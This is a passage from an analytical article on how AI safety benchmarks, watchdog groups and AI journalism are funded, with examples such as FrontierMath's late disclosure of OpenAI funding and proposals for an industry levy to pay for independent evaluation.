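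Industry can influence a scorecard by helping to choose what it measures. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that industry partners identified the harms of most concern. The firm developed an accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations, several of which build models. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. That is a reasonable place to start, but the index cannot help someone who suspects a model of discriminating against job applicants.

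### A benchmark, a watchdog and a fund for reporters

The research group Epoch AI learned that the timing of a funding disclosure matters. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

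Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, and the problems were useful whoever paid for them. But readers could not take into account a conflict of interest they did not know about. Epoch responded by creating a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Ideally, an evaluator should name its funder when it first publishes a test, and tell contributors who the funder is before they start work.

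The Midas Project can do much of its work cheaply from public documents, but defending that work costs more. After OpenAI's subpoena in 2025, its founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers had become reluctant to cover the group. A funder that pays only for research would leave such a group exposed, because legal fees may be its largest expense.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer, gives grants for individual stories, and pays early-career journalists to work in established newsrooms. Those newsrooms edit their own stories, which limits a donor's influence over the wording. But a donor can still affect which subjects get covered, because an editor with a small budget is more likely to take on a reporter whose salary someone else pays.

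### A few donors, or a levy

Critics object that a small group of donors with strong views about AI pays for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded Epoch AI and the Tarbell Center. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In his interview with CJR, Hamilton summed up the motive behind non-profit news as "I want to change how you think about the world".

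Shared funding probably affects which findings exist more than whether they are accurate. A donor's opinions do not make a finding false, and outsiders can check a published dataset whoever paid for it. But donors who worry about catastrophe may pay several groups to test the most capable models while nobody tests a mid-sized vendor's hiring software, and readers are less likely to notice a missing report than a biased one. Groups that depend on the same donor may also hesitate to criticise one another, or a company in which the donor has invested.

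A publisher could reduce the risk by naming each project's funders beside the findings, not showing drafts to donors, and taking no more than perhaps a fifth of its budget from any one donor. A new organisation would struggle to meet that limit because it usually needs one large gift to start. It could set a date for meeting the limit and report its progress every year.

Owono proposes a fund that the whole industry would pay into, modelled on the universal service funds that expanded internet access. She argues that companies whose products harm society should help pay to reduce that harm. Even a levy of 0.01 per cent on $100 billion of sales would raise $10 million a year. A company would owe the same amount whatever a publisher wrote about it.

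The American board that oversees company auditors already works in much this way. Listed companies must pay it a fee based on their market value, and the financial regulator approves its budget. No company can punish the board by withholding money, but Congress could abolish it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have done so, although the Senate removed that provision.

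A compulsory levy would need legislation, which AI companies could lobby to weaken. A voluntary fund could start sooner, but a company that expected bad findings could leave, and that threat alone might make a publisher cautious. Whoever distributed the money would also have power over the publishers who received it. Letting the companies run the fund would recreate the conflict of interest it was meant to remove, and publishers might hesitate to criticise officials if a government ran it.

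Gujarat's system suggests a way to limit that power. A levy could pay for routine audits, a lottery could assign them to qualified organisations, and a separate body could recheck a sample. This would work less well for investigations, which often begin with a tip and may take months without finding anything, so donors and subscribers would still have to pay for them.
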